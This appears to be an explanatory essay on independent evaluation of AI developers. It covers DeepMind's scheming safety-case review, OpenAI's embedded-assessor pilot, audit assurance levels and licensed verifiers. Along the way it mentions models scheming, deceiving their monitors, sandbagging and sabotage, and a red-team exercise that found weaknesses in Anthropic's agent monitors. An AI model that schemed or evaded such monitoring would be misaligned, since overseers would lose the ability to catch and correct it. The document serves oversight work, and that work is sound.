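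Governments have their own reasons to prefer certain results. CAISI belongs to NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American business and may not welcome a finding that embarrasses a leading American company. Elected leaders can also change what an agency studies, as the White House did when it told NIST to remove several topics from its risk framework. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports a different objection from OpenAI, which says the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and argues that the industry can stay safe by hosting outside organisations.

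Even a government institute may not control the tests it takes part in. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by an international network of these institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. A country that helps write the tests in this way may still be unable to check the results.

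### Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case

Outside reviewers can also examine the developer's reasoning instead of testing the model again. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The six reviewers came from City St George's, University of London, and two AI governance groups, SaferAI and Arcadia Impact, and each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

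DeepMind wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that causing such harm would require both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked sufficient stealth or sufficient awareness. The conclusion therefore depends on whether severe harm requires both abilities and whether the tests measured them well.

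The reviewers found little support for the requirement. DeepMind reasoned that normal oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need equal skill. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison. They offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth to cause serious harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

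Both counterexamples were accidents, so they are limited evidence about sabotage. They show that one change can do enormous damage once it passes ordinary checks, but a saboteur would still have to get the change past those checks. That might take some stealth, but less than DeepMind assumed. Knight Capital's loss was also below $1 billion, one of the reviewers' own thresholds for severe harm.

The reviewers had to choose a threshold because DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". The paper also didn't make clear whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the argument covered a person misusing a scheming model. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or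 had written it purely as research.

It was also unclear how long the conclusion would remain valid. Situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, so DeepMind has commercial reasons to develop it, but the model is supposed to be safe partly because it lacks this ability. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would show that it no longer applied.

The review took about four person-months, which is little work for a company of Google's size, and it uncovered problems that could change what a decision-maker concludes from the safety case. But some of the gaps may exist only in the published paper. DeepMind may have a detailed hazard analysis that it chose not to publish, and reviewers who work only from public documents can't tell. The reviewers also had an interest in showing that their method worked, since one of their aims was to recommend how others should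 do such reviews. They did admit that one part of the method, a formal weighing of the evidence, produced nothing directly useful.

DeepMind published its reasoning and released its tests, which made the criticism possible. The reviewers praised it for being unusually explicit. A company that publishes only "we judged the model safe" gives reviewers much less to criticise. Readers who treat a list of gaps as a sign of carelessness will encourage companies to publish less.

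### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they can look for records that public documents leave out. Anthropic had already promised to host such evaluators when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026. Ten days later, OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these principles gives the company time to fix problems before publication.

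OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four organisations on 16 November. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research was to send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR was to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests had missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
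- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, would spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called all four good choices but thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a reviewer should still tell readers if the company under review has tried to buy it.

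Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve the individual evaluators and may check them for security problems and conflicts of interest. The evaluators can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning, along with selected tests and past transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

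Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model was deceiving its monitors, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it could not tell the public. The attack on Hugging Face showed why outside scrutiny of such models is valuable. The committee is a useful safeguard if its members act on what they read.

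Under a different restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI help decide which of its employees' criticisms readers see. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

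Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. It also mentions earlier projects in which Apollo and OpenAI jointly tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. That experience should help Apollo know where to look, but it also means Apollo may be judging training methods it helped test, and auditors usually avoid reviewing work they took part in.

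### The argument over access

Critics thought the pilot fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If employees OpenAI has not approved contact Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show what employees say to one another about a problem. Transluce, too, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

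If employees have to go through OpenAI to speak to a reviewer, they lose much of the benefit of being able to tell someone outside the company. For the same reason, managers should not choose whom an internal auditor interviews.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz argues that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge, but acknowledges that OpenAI had no legal obligation to do any of this. A cautious first stage would be reasonable if wider access follows. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

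By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, according to Faisal. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to check.

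OpenAI's announcement had offered Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (checkpoints are versions of a model saved at different points in its training). The plural suggests more than one model, but "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, and the offer described only the first stage. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. An exact list of models, training runs and records would have left much less to dispute.

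Chen also said OpenAI was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still negotiating. Apollo's c in the reporting model is easy to see here, because Apollo complained about the company that was still deciding how much access to give it. Apollo went public anyway, so its right to explain its limits had some practical value. But the complaint may also have made OpenAI less willing to invite it back, and other evaluators will notice what happens next.

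### Levels of assurance

Readers of an outside review need to know how much the reviewers could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would indicate this. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly study a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential material, accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them, and examine risks across the whole company.

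If the hospital's supplier had a first-level audit, the auditors might test the assistant but accept the supplier's account of how it handles complaints. At the second level, they could read the complaints and interview the people who answered them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. They recommend the first for advanced AI companies in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

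Their auditors would examine how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave, so an audit could cover the incentives of the company's own testers. They would also choose their own criteria instead of just checking the measures the company had picked. Each conclusion would state its assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major update. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

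Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their independence by disclosing financial ties and working under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People who move between auditing and industry, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also see an urgent need for research into alternatives to payment by the audited company. They call for an inspection body for auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets.

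Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work or influence if companies adopted its proposals. The proposals are still worth considering, because people who do evaluations know best where companies obstruct them. Readers can put more trust in the recommendations that would restrict evaluators as well as developers, such as giving an outside body the power to withdraw accreditation.

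### Working inside the company

Charnock and colleagues think outsiders cannot properly assess a company's internal use of AI without working there, and two short trials in 2026 support this view. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not question the model involved or directly access data about the infrastructure, and there was so much material that they had to give substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

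Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. The company could refuse a request only if it gave the evaluators a specific reason. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce leaves decisions about access to OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues also call for continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months, whereas Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

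Under the proposal, companies could remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to follow. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, they would go to a government body if the company's own oversight had failed.

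### Licensed verification organisations

Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators will make it normal for companies to set the terms of their own evaluation. They also note that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation business, so a developer is helping to build the market for evaluating AI developers. They prefer independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements.

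Each finding would apply only to a particular version and use. If a verification organisation approved the hospital assistant for handovers on an adult ward, the approval would not extend to a children's ward or to the next version of the software. This would stop a supplier from advertising one good result as proof that all its products are safe. Verifying each version and use separately would take a lot of work, so lawmakers would decide which uses are dangerous enough to need it. For example, they might require verification for a model that screens job applicants but not for the same model when it drafts emails.

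A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state officially designate organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require any AI company to use them. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five such organisations, and Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce to assess large developers every six months.

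A licence shows that an organisation is qualified, but a company can still choose the most lenient licensed organisation. Kalkar and colleagues therefore also want a fund to distribute money to qualified organisations, so that companies don't pay their evaluators directly. This comes closest to the central pool in Gujarat. The researchers' employers include an evaluation foundation and the company Humane Intelligence, so they too may benefit if the idea is adopted.

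The two proposals differ on which danger is greater. Charnock and colleagues are mainly concerned that off-site reviewers will miss what matters, while Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedded reviewers will come to work on the company's terms. An independent fund could pay for embedded evaluators, which would address part of both concerns, but the company would still control access to its offices and systems.

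### Who selects, pays, sees and publishes

The table compares the arrangements and proposals. The first four rows describe current practice and the last three describe what the proposals would change.

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who sees everything | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by invitation | The developer | Sometimes the developer | The developer | The reviewer, sometimes only with the developer's approval |
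| Government testing | The government, if the developer cooperates | Taxpayers | The developer | The government or the developer |
| DeepMind safety-case review | The reviewers chose the case | The reviewers each gave a day a week | DeepMind | The reviewers |
| OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and office space | OpenAI | Transluce, except on internal-only models and information OpenAI has removed |
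| Frontier AI auditing | The company, under terms that limit shopping around | Still to be settled, preferably with less dependence on the company | At the highest level, auditors see enough to rule out major deception | Auditors and companies, with full reports for the board |
| Embedded assessments | The developer, under terms agreed in advance | Depends on the agreed terms | Evaluators see what comparable employees see | Evaluators, with narrow limits on what the company can remove |
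| Verification organisations | A licensing body decides who qualifies | A fund separate from the evaluators | Evaluators see what they need for a defined use | The organisation issues its findings, good or bad |

Outside reviewers currently seem to give up either access or the freedom to publish. The people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case could publish what they liked but saw only public documents. Transluce can see unreleased models but cannot publish what it learns about them. An organisation that commissions an outside review could improve on both arrangements by agreeing beforehand that the reviewer will send an unedited report to the board and publish a list of everything the company refused to show. Publishing that list would not reveal the company's secrets. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for documenting such conditions, called AEF-1, which Transluce plans to use.

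### The case against relying on outsiders

Outside reviewers may have reasons to exaggerate danger. An evaluator whose donors worry about AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. Some evaluators campaign for stricter rules. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which companies have more reason to buy if they fear their own models. Even a reviewer with none of these interests could lean one way without realising it, like the agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues.

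There is little evidence about how often evaluators overstate AI risks. NPR reports that an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to concern in the field and calls for new regulation, but a strong reaction does not show that a finding was exaggerated. To check for overstatement, companies can include harmless models in a test without telling reviewers which ones they are, as Taylor and colleagues did in their sandbagging exercise. Publishing the tests also helps because sceptics can then repeat them.

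A review can also make people too confident. Suppose 20 per cent of comparable AI systems have a serious flaw, and a reviewer with narrow access finds 30 per cent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the system has a flaw is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

so it has fallen only from 20 to 15 per cent. If the reviewer could find 90 per cent of serious flaws, a clean report would reduce the chance to about 2 per cent. The hospital might react to both reports in the same way, by buying the assistant and cutting back its own checks. In the first case, patients could be worse off than if nobody had reviewed the system.

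Before the OpenAI pilot began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Even then, a company can advertise that four respected organisations examined it. An evaluator may therefore sometimes do more good by declining an invitation than by accepting poor terms, although it gives up whatever it would have found.

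Companies also have secrets to protect. A description of how to get past a monitor could help an attacker, or a future model trained on the text, so it makes sense to fix the weakness before publishing the description. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off the premises. But a supervisor who follows evaluators around may discourage employees from talking to them.

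Brundage and colleagues suggest that when information is too sensitive to share, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditors. This might satisfy a company's security staff, but the summary can omit a serious finding, as happened in Anthropic's exercise with models trained to commit sabotage.
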